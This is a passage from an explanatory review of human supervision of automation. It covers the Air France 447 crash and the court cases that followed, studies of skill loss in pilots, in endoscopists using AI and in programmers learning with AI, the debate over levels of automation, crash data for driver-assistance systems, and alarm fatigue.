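The BEA asked whether another crew would have behaved the same way. The comparison suggests that another crew might well have neglected the procedure and doubted the warning, but would probably not have kept pulling up into a stall. The pilots of a TAM flight in November 2003 also pulled up at first. After the autopilot disconnected, both pulled back on the stick, one of them to its limit, and the nose reached 13 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times, and they responded by pushing the nose down hard. Their altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

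### Startle, training, design and the probes

Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud alarm. Surprise can occur without a loud noise, when events contradict what a person expects, and it may last until they find an explanation. The large, rapid stick movements in the first seconds fit startle well, as does the disorganised way the other copilot read out the fault messages. Airbus had warned airlines in 2008 about startle in such failures and had urged crews to make measured inputs.

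Startle is a weak explanation for nose-up inputs that continued for minutes, and many of the other crews had presumably been startled too. The BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload missed sounds because visual tasks occupied their attention. That could explain why neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, but so could the disbelief that other crews described. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a more noticeable warning helps people who didn't hear it but not those who heard it and thought it false.

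The evidence about training is more direct. The pilot flying had practised with unreliable speeds in a simulator in February 2009, four months before the accident. Air France's exercise took place at low altitude, and all three speeds went wrong in a similar way, so no fault message appeared and the crew had to notice that the speed didn't match the pitch and thrust. Air France pilots told investigators that the exercise involved little or no surprise. The crew of flight 447 instead faced many messages and warnings at 35,000 feet. The copilots had received no high-altitude training in the unreliable-speed procedure or in manual flying. This lack of training is separate from any loss of skill caused by years of automation.

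Their stall training was also limited. Airline courses taught pilots to recognise an approaching stall at low altitude, and simulators could not reproduce how an A330 behaves in a full stall. An Airbus training manual called training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary because of the aircraft's protections. But the failure that returned control to the pilots also removed the protection against stalling. Bainbridge's argument applies closely, because the designers had used automation to justify less training for when it failed.

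The cockpit's design made the diagnosis harder. The fault display reported lost functions, but the crew had to recognise for themselves that the airspeed was unreliable and choose the procedure for it. The two sidesticks also moved independently, so the copilot on the left could not feel that his colleague was pulling back. Together with the intermittent warning and the flight director, these features help to explain why two other pilots did not correct the error, but do less to explain the initial climb.

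The probes had a known problem. In 2001 the French authorities ordered airlines to replace an earlier type on the A330 after speed readings had fluctuated or disappeared. In September 2007 Airbus recommended replacing the type that flight 447 carried with a newer model, which it said would perform better in severe icing. A revised bulletin in November 2008 dropped that claim. Nine of the 16 incidents known to Airbus took place in 2008, and Air Caraïbes decided to replace the probes on all its A330s. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that it did not need to make the change compulsory.

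A different probe might have prevented the handover, but this isn't certain. In the manufacturer's tests in February 2009, the newer model did better in icing, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every high-altitude condition. The minimum certification rules covered icing from supercooled water only up to about 30,000 feet. Airbus had added its own tests with ice crystals, but researchers knew too little about the crystals in high clouds to be sure the tests were realistic.

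The decision to tolerate the fault depended on assumptions about the pilots. Airbus classified the loss of speeds as "major", rather than putting it in one of the two more serious categories, on the grounds that crews were trained in the procedure. But none of the 13 crews that the BEA studied had followed it. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the safety assessment relied on a response that real crews did not give. The airlines and Airbus found the earlier incidents reassuring because every aircraft had landed safely, but those incidents could also have shown them that one of the main safeguards wasn't working.

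These explanations are compatible, since the probes caused the handover, while training and design made the stall harder to recognise. The steep initial climb remains the least well explained part of the accident. Startle is a plausible but unproven cause of it.

### The court cases

The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, although most of the causes it lists are things the crew did or failed to do. French courts had to decide whether Air France and Airbus had been negligent and whether that negligence had caused the deaths.

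In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both. Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the problems with the probes and failed to inform airline crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots adequately.

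The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". This is compatible with the investigators' account of what the pilots did, because a pilot's error can result from poor training or missing information. The earlier incidents partly support both sides, since they show that the companies had warning of the danger, but also that crews of similar aircraft had kept control while making little use of the procedure.

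Airbus and Air France have consistently denied criminal liability and said they would appeal. According to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026), lawyers expected the case to go to France's highest court, where the argument would be about points of law rather than what happened in the cockpit.

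## Skill loss in people who supervise

Flight 447's copilots lacked training in manual flying at high altitude, whereas Bainbridge's prediction concerned skills that operators once had and then lost.

A person taking over may lack hand skills, such as moving the controls smoothly while scanning the instruments, or the thinking skills needed to keep track of the situation and work out which instrument is wrong. Newcomers may never have learned either kind of skill because the machine did the work from the start, so they need teaching rather than the practice that can refresh a lost skill. To tell whether a skill was lost or never learned, researchers have to know what people could do beforehand, and most studies lack that measurement.

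In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well if they had learned them well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots who supervise automation, however, haven't stopped flying. They still watch the computer navigate and can switch it off to practise, which might be enough to keep both kinds of skill.

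### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. The pilots flew a NASA simulator with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's guidance, and then by hand using only the basic instruments. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but didn't point out problems.

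The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though only two said they ever practised with all the aids off. When they flew arrivals from the basic instruments, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with four of 48 speeds on autopilot. In missed approaches, where the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when the autothrottle managed the thrust, but only two of 32 when they flew from the basic instruments. This difference looks more like trouble with the autothrottle than a loss of hand skill.

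The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon. After that, four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors. Many lost track of where they were and what came next, though the pilots still remembered how to work the equipment.

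The pilots then faced three instrument faults, with the warnings that normally identify such faults secretly disabled:

| | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The false airspeed resembled the failure on flight 447. All but one of the pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen of the 16 responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half set off the warning no more than twice, and the other half set it off four to 13 times. Nearly all noticed the fault and eventually diagnosed it, so the difficulty for many was keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime.

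About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the skills it replaces. But the pilots who made more errors may just have been less attentive that day. The study tested each pilot once, so it can't show that anyone had declined. The pilots' own reports of thorough early training are the only evidence that they had once been better.

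### Fine control and recent practice

Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, looked for smaller ones. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without a flight director, and measured how far each pilot strayed from the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school did.

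*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours but had made 3.4 landings in the past month, while the first officers had made 16.6. The experimenters disabled the autopilot before the final approach. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) then strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence test. These counts are small, but the captains' average deviations were also more than twice as large. However, the captains were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft.

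Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that pilots on long-haul fleets lose manual skill through lack of practice. Automation only partly explains that lack. In the 2014 study, both groups flew highly automated Airbuses with similar cockpits, and the captains landed less often largely because their flights were longer. The two lines of research are compatible, because a pilot's flying can become less precise long before it becomes dangerous.

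### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known study of skill loss from AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the centres switched it on or off according to the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

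The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

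Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or to go without it, so something else may have caused the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urged caution about blaming AI alone. The paper itself contains several reasons for doubt:

- **Workload.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking.
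- **Different patients.** The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases.
- **Regression to the mean.** The two centres with the highest initial rates fell the most, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the rate before anyone had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Hurried examinations or healthier patients could explain this pattern. Doctors' skills could also have declined, with AI making up for only part of the loss. If so, trials that compare AI with unassisted doctors at the same centres exaggerate its benefit.

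Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a short period, and give this as a reason to discount other trends over time. The same argument makes rapid skill loss less likely. They suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which is closer to complacency than to skill loss.

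In reply to letters to the journal from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for well-designed trials. There is also evidence against skill loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

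### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence is stronger for skills that people never acquire, because researchers can assign newcomers to learn with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes such an experiment at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult a chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

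The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which people need to be able to do when AI-written code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that the other group had to resolve on their own.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and still finished in about 22 minutes. But the programmers chose these approaches themselves, and those who were keener to learn may have asked better questions.

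Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, added a delayed test. They analysed 55 students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI features:

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

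The gap appeared immediately and did not grow significantly, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have learned less rather than forgotten faster. They also spent a third less time on the work, which may explain part of the gap. The quiz covered general concepts and details of the students' own programs, and people can be expected to remember code better if they wrote it. Bergh and Vassar did not ask the students to write or repair a new program without help. They cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners in which AI had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

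*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change in ability, though with logic puzzles instead of code. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for the AI's help did worse once it was no longer available.

Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of substituting AI for practice improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. A user who is losing interest might both improve slowly and lean on AI, so the records can't show which came first.

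These studies provide little evidence about programmers who already have the skill. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial with AI-assisted developers, but it measured how easily others could maintain their code, not what the developers could do themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. It attributes this to the limits of the available data: experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and data from AI tools in use cover many people but don't record what they learn.

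### From lost skill to failed takeover

A loss of skill matters for supervision only if it makes takeovers worse, and few of these studies measured a takeover:

| Study | Ability tested without the machine | Response to an unexpected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Hand-flying and navigation | Yes, to three instrument faults |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | Accuracy of an approach | In part; the autopilot failed, but scoring began later |
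| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Accuracy of an approach | Not an aim of the study |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Finding adenomas | No; the AI was off by schedule |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz, including debugging | No |
| Bergh and Vassar | Recall of code and concepts | No |

Casner and colleagues linked wandering thoughts both to pilots' errors in navigating or flying and to their errors in handling faults. They did not report whether the pilots who navigated or flew worst also handled the faults worst.

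The inference is strongest where taking over means using the lost skill. A pilot who can't follow the beam by hand can't safely land that way in cloud, and a programmer who can't debug can't repair an agent's faulty code. The inference is weaker where a takeover needs little skill, as in most of the airspeed failures before flight 447, or leaves little time to use it, as in the Anhui crash.

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that for AI agents "oversight degrades the overseer". The programming experiments support part of this, since people who hand over a task learn less about it. But the participants used a chat assistant for less than an hour rather than supervising an agent for months. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because users don't have to think through a series of questions, but they did not test this.

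### Practice and rotation

Scheduled manual practice is the obvious remedy, and the evidence for it is stronger for hand skills than for thinking skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that recent manual flying keeps a pilot accurate, although they did not compare pilots who were given extra practice with pilots who were not. Casner and colleagues recommend practising without the flight director, because following its commands probably doesn't maintain a pilot's instrument scanning skills.

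To maintain diagnostic skills, they suggest more frequent practice in flight or on computer-based simulators. But the seven pilots in their study who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others on any of the three faults, possibly because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Air France's exercise before flight 447 had the same weakness. To help pilots with unfamiliar faults, simulator training probably has to vary the faults and introduce them without warning.

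Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers to protect their attention, which gives them rest but no practice at the task. Haslbeck and Hoermann propose rotating pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flying so that they do more landings. Their comparison of the two fleets makes it plausible that this would help, but they did not test it.

In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The Polish centres already did something similar, since 47% of their examinations after the AI arrived were done without it, but detection in those examinations still fell. If the fall was real, ordinary work without AI was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback on missed growths might do more. If AI does find growths that doctors miss, practising on a simulator would avoid the risk to patients of being examined without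 it. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This would give a hospital the earlier measurement that most of these studies lacked, though it would not preserve anyone's skill.

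## Whether partial automation worsens overall safety

Automation can cause inattention, mode confusion and lost skill, but a system with all of these problems can still be safer than a person working alone. It may prevent many ordinary errors but lead to a few bad accidents. The net effect depends on how often the automation fails, how often the person then fails to recover, and how much harm follows.

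For a car, this can be written as the expected harm per million kilometres:

harm without automation = M

harm with automation = A + f × q × H

Partial automation makes driving safer overall when the harm it prevents while working as intended is greater than the harm from failures the driver misses. The harm prevented is M − A, where M is the harm done when the driver does everything and A is the harm done while the automation works as intended. The harm from missed failures is f × q × H, where f is the number of failures that only the driver can correct, q is the share of those the driver misses, and H is the average harm per miss.

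In this invented example, the unit is the harm of an average crash, M is 1.0 and A is 0.6. The driver misses one failure in 50, and each miss does twice the harm of an average crash.

| Failures per million km | Harm from missed failures | Total harm | Compared with 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.8 | Safer |
| 10 | 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.0 | The same |
| 20 | 20 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.8 | 1.4 | More dangerous |

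In practice, q, the share of failures that drivers miss, isn't fixed, because people check reliable systems less. Suppose engineers cut failures from 20 to 2 per million kilometres, and drivers come to miss one in ten instead of one in 50. The total is 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.0, so a tenfold gain in reliability only makes the car as safe as an unaided driver. But because q can't exceed 1, a car with fewer than 0.2 failures per million kilometres is safer than an unaided driver even if its driver misses all of them. The danger is therefore greatest at intermediate reliability, where automation is good enough for people to stop watching but still fails too often to be left alone.

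### Laboratory evidence for a trade-off

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published a well-known test of how people perform when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, keeping varying amounts of control. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had shifted from working the problem out to receiving an answer. Those who had kept an intermediate amount of control did better, which encouraged designers to look for an intermediate level of automation.

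In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if it shows no consistent trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
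| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but it also tended to make people worse at taking over. Christopher Wickens, one of the four researchers, calls this the lumberjack effect. The title of his 2021 NASA talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, explains the analogy. The team found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without becoming worse at taking over, which is evidence against a happy medium.

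They did report a threshold between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. Automation can also gather information or carry out an action. In the six experiments that compared help with analysis to help with choosing an action, help with choosing was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) but worse performance after a failure (−0.90). They advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a bad takeover would have serious consequences. A collision warning is on the safer side of this threshold, unlike a car that steers itself.

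The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group. The correlations also can't supply values for q or H, because they use rankings based on whether conditions differed significantly, not on how much. A small but consistent loss would therefore get the same score as a very large one.

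### The dispute over expert operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degrees of automation form a usable scale. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and then dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale.

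Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed nuclear power crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a whole control room. The crews used a computerised procedure system with four settings, from manual to highly automated. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, rather than falling as predicted. Their workload and their performance when something failed didn't change.

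Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020):

- **The wrong thing failed.** The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The procedure system went on working, and a working assistant may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- **Routine performance was missing.** Without a measure of it, nobody could compare the gain in normal operation with the loss after a failure.
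- **The awareness test was indirect.** It asked which readings were important at a given moment, not what they were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- **There were few crews.** With eight in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference.
- **The crews' own ratings fitted the trade-off.** They reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

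Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), maintaining that the evidence doesn't support applying the model to complex work.

The first objection is the most damaging, because q in the formula is about failures of the automation itself. The nuclear experiment is reasonable evidence that trained crews can follow a plant while software handles much of the procedure, but the crews never had to take over from software that had gone wrong. The objection doesn't show that the trade-off holds for professionals, though. The trade-off has fair support for students on laboratory tasks, while for professionals it remains plausible but largely untested in experiments of this kind.

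The two camps also disagree about the concept of situation awareness. Safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised it in 2004. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) calls their critique "thoroughly debunked" by a 2008 paper, but Wickens co-wrote that paper, so it was hardly neutral. Whoever is right, designers should give more weight to what people did after a failure than to how aware they seemed before it.

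### Crashes and insurance claims

Crash statistics avoid some of these problems because they include ordinary owners, routine driving and failures. For a fair comparison, the cars without partial automation should also have automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent and otherwise leaves the driver in charge. Carmakers usually sell partial automation together with such features, so a simple comparison with older cars would credit partial automation with preventing crashes that emergency braking prevented.

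The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studies insurance claims. In an early bulletin, HLDI linked the lane centring in Nissan's ProPILOT Assist to lower losses but warned that it might be premature to credit the feature. When HLDI looked at the Nissan Rogue again in 2021, it found that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower with forward collision warning and emergency braking, and that ProPILOT added no further reduction (IIHS, 2024). BMW's Driving Assistant Plus didn't add a significant benefit either. But most claims come from minor, low-speed collisions, which could hide an effect on motorways.

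Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that effect in police-reported crashes from 17 US states. She counted only crash types that partial automation might prevent, and compared cars that had it with cars that had only the crash-avoidance features. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
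|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

ProPILOT may not be the reason for the Rogue's good motorway figures, because rear-end crashes also dropped 43% on slow roads, and the system can't explain much of that. Drivers seldom use it on those roads, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Cicchino suspects other differences between the cars or their owners. People who pay for an optional driver-assistance system may drive differently from people who don't. Headlights may also matter, since Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane departures on motorways was largest in the dark. She concludes there is no convincing evidence that partial automation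 prevents crashes.

That is a fair conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the systems do nothing. Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled in total but not on which roads. Suppose ordinary Rogues did half of their driving on motorways and Rogues with ProPILOT did 60%. Even if the system had no effect, the equipped cars would appear to have 20% more motorway crashes per mile of total travel and 20% fewer elsewhere. Correcting for this would change the rear-end ratios from 0.74 to 0.62 on motorways and from 0.57 to 0.71 on slow roads, so the larger benefit would be on motorways, where the system runs. These shares are invented, and the slow-road benefit would still need another explanation, but the example shows how much the results depend on the unknown split of driving between road types.

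She also didn't know when the systems were on. In one trial she cites, Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version, with individuals ranging from 0.2% to 65%. Another study found that drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it. If drivers use a system for 20% of their miles, the overall crash ratio is 0.90 if the system halves the crash rate while it is on and 1.10 if it raises the rate by half. The BMW interval includes both ratios, so it can't distinguish between these two effects.

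Other comparisons have similar problems. Tesla has published lower crash rates for cars using Autopilot, but Cicchino reports that the gap shrank when the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted for how much of that driving was on motorways. A comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in the relevant crashes. In another study, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than in similar conditions without it, but hard braking is only a rough proxy for crashes.

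NHTSA's count of Autopilot crashes can't be converted into a crash rate without the miles driven, and mileage data are scarce even for driverless cars. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, IIHS could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars are Level 4, with nobody on board who has to take over, so the result is weak evidence about supervised automation, though it does suggest that poor supervision is not an inevitable part of automated driving.

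IIHS has softened its tone. In 2024 its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. In July 2026 he told WTOP News (*New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026) that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he still worried about distraction. The article mentions no new crash study of Level 2 cars. A recent HLDI analysis of Mazdas, described in a Mazda press release (2026), found property-damage claims 13% lower with the most basic set of features and 39% lower with the fullest. The largest additional gains came from forward emergency braking with pedestrian detection and from reverse emergency braking, not from automation that a driver has to supervise.

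Even a very good Level 2 system could prevent only a small share of crashes. Cicchino calculates that 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate highways. A system in use for half of interstate miles could therefore prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. Because the possible benefit is this small, a modest rise in distraction could cancel it.

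### Aviation's record

Airliners have a much longer record. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated that air travel worldwide killed one passenger for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while cockpits became far more automated.

Automation isn't the only reason aviation became safer, because engines, weather forecasting, terrain warnings and crew training improved in the same decades. But the safety record is hard to reconcile with the view that putting people in a supervisory role makes a system more dangerous overall. If it had greatly increased the risk, the other improvements would have had to reduce risk even more to produce the same record.

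Aviation's experience with automation is less reassuring about cars. An airliner has two trained pilots who must pass regular checks, and at cruising altitude they usually have minutes to sort out a problem. The driver of a Level 2 car may have had no training in the system, has no colleague and may have only three seconds. The chance that the human fails to take over in time could therefore be low in a cockpit and high in a car, even if the automation were equally reliable.

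### The rescues nobody counts

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often handovers fail because investigators mostly study the ones that went wrong. For example, a later review classified 58% of the cases in a 2019 list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. That percentage doesn't show how often being out of the loop leads to an accident or incident, because the list omits flights on which the pilot recovered and nobody wrote a report.

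A Lion Air crew stopped a runaway stabiliser on a Boeing 737 MAX, but their rescue is widely known only because the aircraft crashed the next day with different pilots. Other crews handled speed-probe failures before Air France 447, but those failures received much closer attention after that accident. A driver who brakes in time for something the automation missed usually leaves no public record.

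Accident records omit automation failures that people corrected in time, which makes people look less capable and automation more reliable than they are. They also omit accidents that automation prevented, such as when an autopilot kept a plane on course where a tired pilot would have strayed. Counting accidents therefore can't settle whether partial automation improves or worsens overall safety.

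Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, build a broader argument on this asymmetry. They call variation in what people do "an indispensable asset", because no designer can foresee all the conditions of real work, and systems keep running largely because people fill the gaps. Engineers tend to treat this variation as a defect to be removed by training, procedures, design or automation. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of anaesthetists who had been given a new computerised monitor for heart surgery. Before each operation, staff went through an elaborate routine of connecting, labelling and calibrating sensors and rearranging windows so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They had to rebuild this display every time, and came to call it the "normal" screen.

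If that is typical, the term A in the formula also depends on people, because their continual small corrections help keep harm low in routine operation. A designer who sees few accidents and removes the supervisor may then find that the automation was less capable than it seemed. For the same reason, emergencies alone are a poor basis for estimating a supervisor's value.

However, Hollnagel and Dekker don't show how large this contribution is. Variation in what people do also includes a pilot pulling Air France 447 into a stall, and a list of helpful improvisations would be as selective as a list of accidents. They argue that the 737 MAX pilots had no chance to adapt because nobody had told them the software existed. That argument supports giving supervisors better information and training, but not leaving every correction to them. Emergency braking, which acts when a driver reacts too late,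 has the clearest safety benefit of any feature in the crash data.

They suggest studying ordinary work and asking the people who do it what gets in their way. Carmakers could do something similar with the data their cars already record. If they logged every time a driver braked or steered because the automation had missed something, along with the type of road and the miles driven with the system on, researchers could estimate f and q directly instead of inferring them from crashes.

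## Habituation to repeated warnings

Designers add alarms to automated systems partly because people are bad at watching for rare faults. But people also stop responding to alarms, a problem that hospital staff call alarm fatigue. The term covers four causes: habituation, tiredness, a reasoned decision to discount the alarm, and annoyance. These causes can look the same in a log of ignored warnings, but they need different remedies.

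Habituation means responding less to a repeated signal. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a basic form of learning that biologists have found in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. It lets an animal save energy for things that matter. Habituation is involuntary and differs from a habit, which is a learned action such as clicking "OK". A habituated person may look at a warning but take in less of it.

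| | Why the person doesn't respond | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The signal is familiar and attracts less attention | A change in the signal, or time without it |
| Tiredness | The person has less attention for everything, including new signals | Rest |
| Reasoned discount | The person notices the signal but knows it is usually wrong | Fewer false alarms |
| Annoyance | The person notices the signal and wants it to stop | Better timing, or fewer interruptions |

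Rest reduces both habituation and tiredness, so recovery after a break doesn't show which one weakened a person's response to a warning. Researchers can distinguish them by presenting a new signal, because a tired person will also respond weakly to it but a habituated person will not.

Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described some of the other causes. One dismissed an alert about resuscitation because it appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. The study also quotes the remark that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A brighter warning would not change this reasoned decision to discount the alerts.

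### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Discounting an alarm can be reasonable even when the alarm is quite accurate. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of dangerous cases and also goes off in 10% of safe ones, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is right:

P(danger | alarm) = (s × b) ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here s is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, f is the share of safe cases that do so, and b is the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. The result is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.0999) = 0.0094, or about 1%. The reason is easier to see in whole numbers:

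| Out of 100,000 cases | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 safe | 9,990 | 89,910 |

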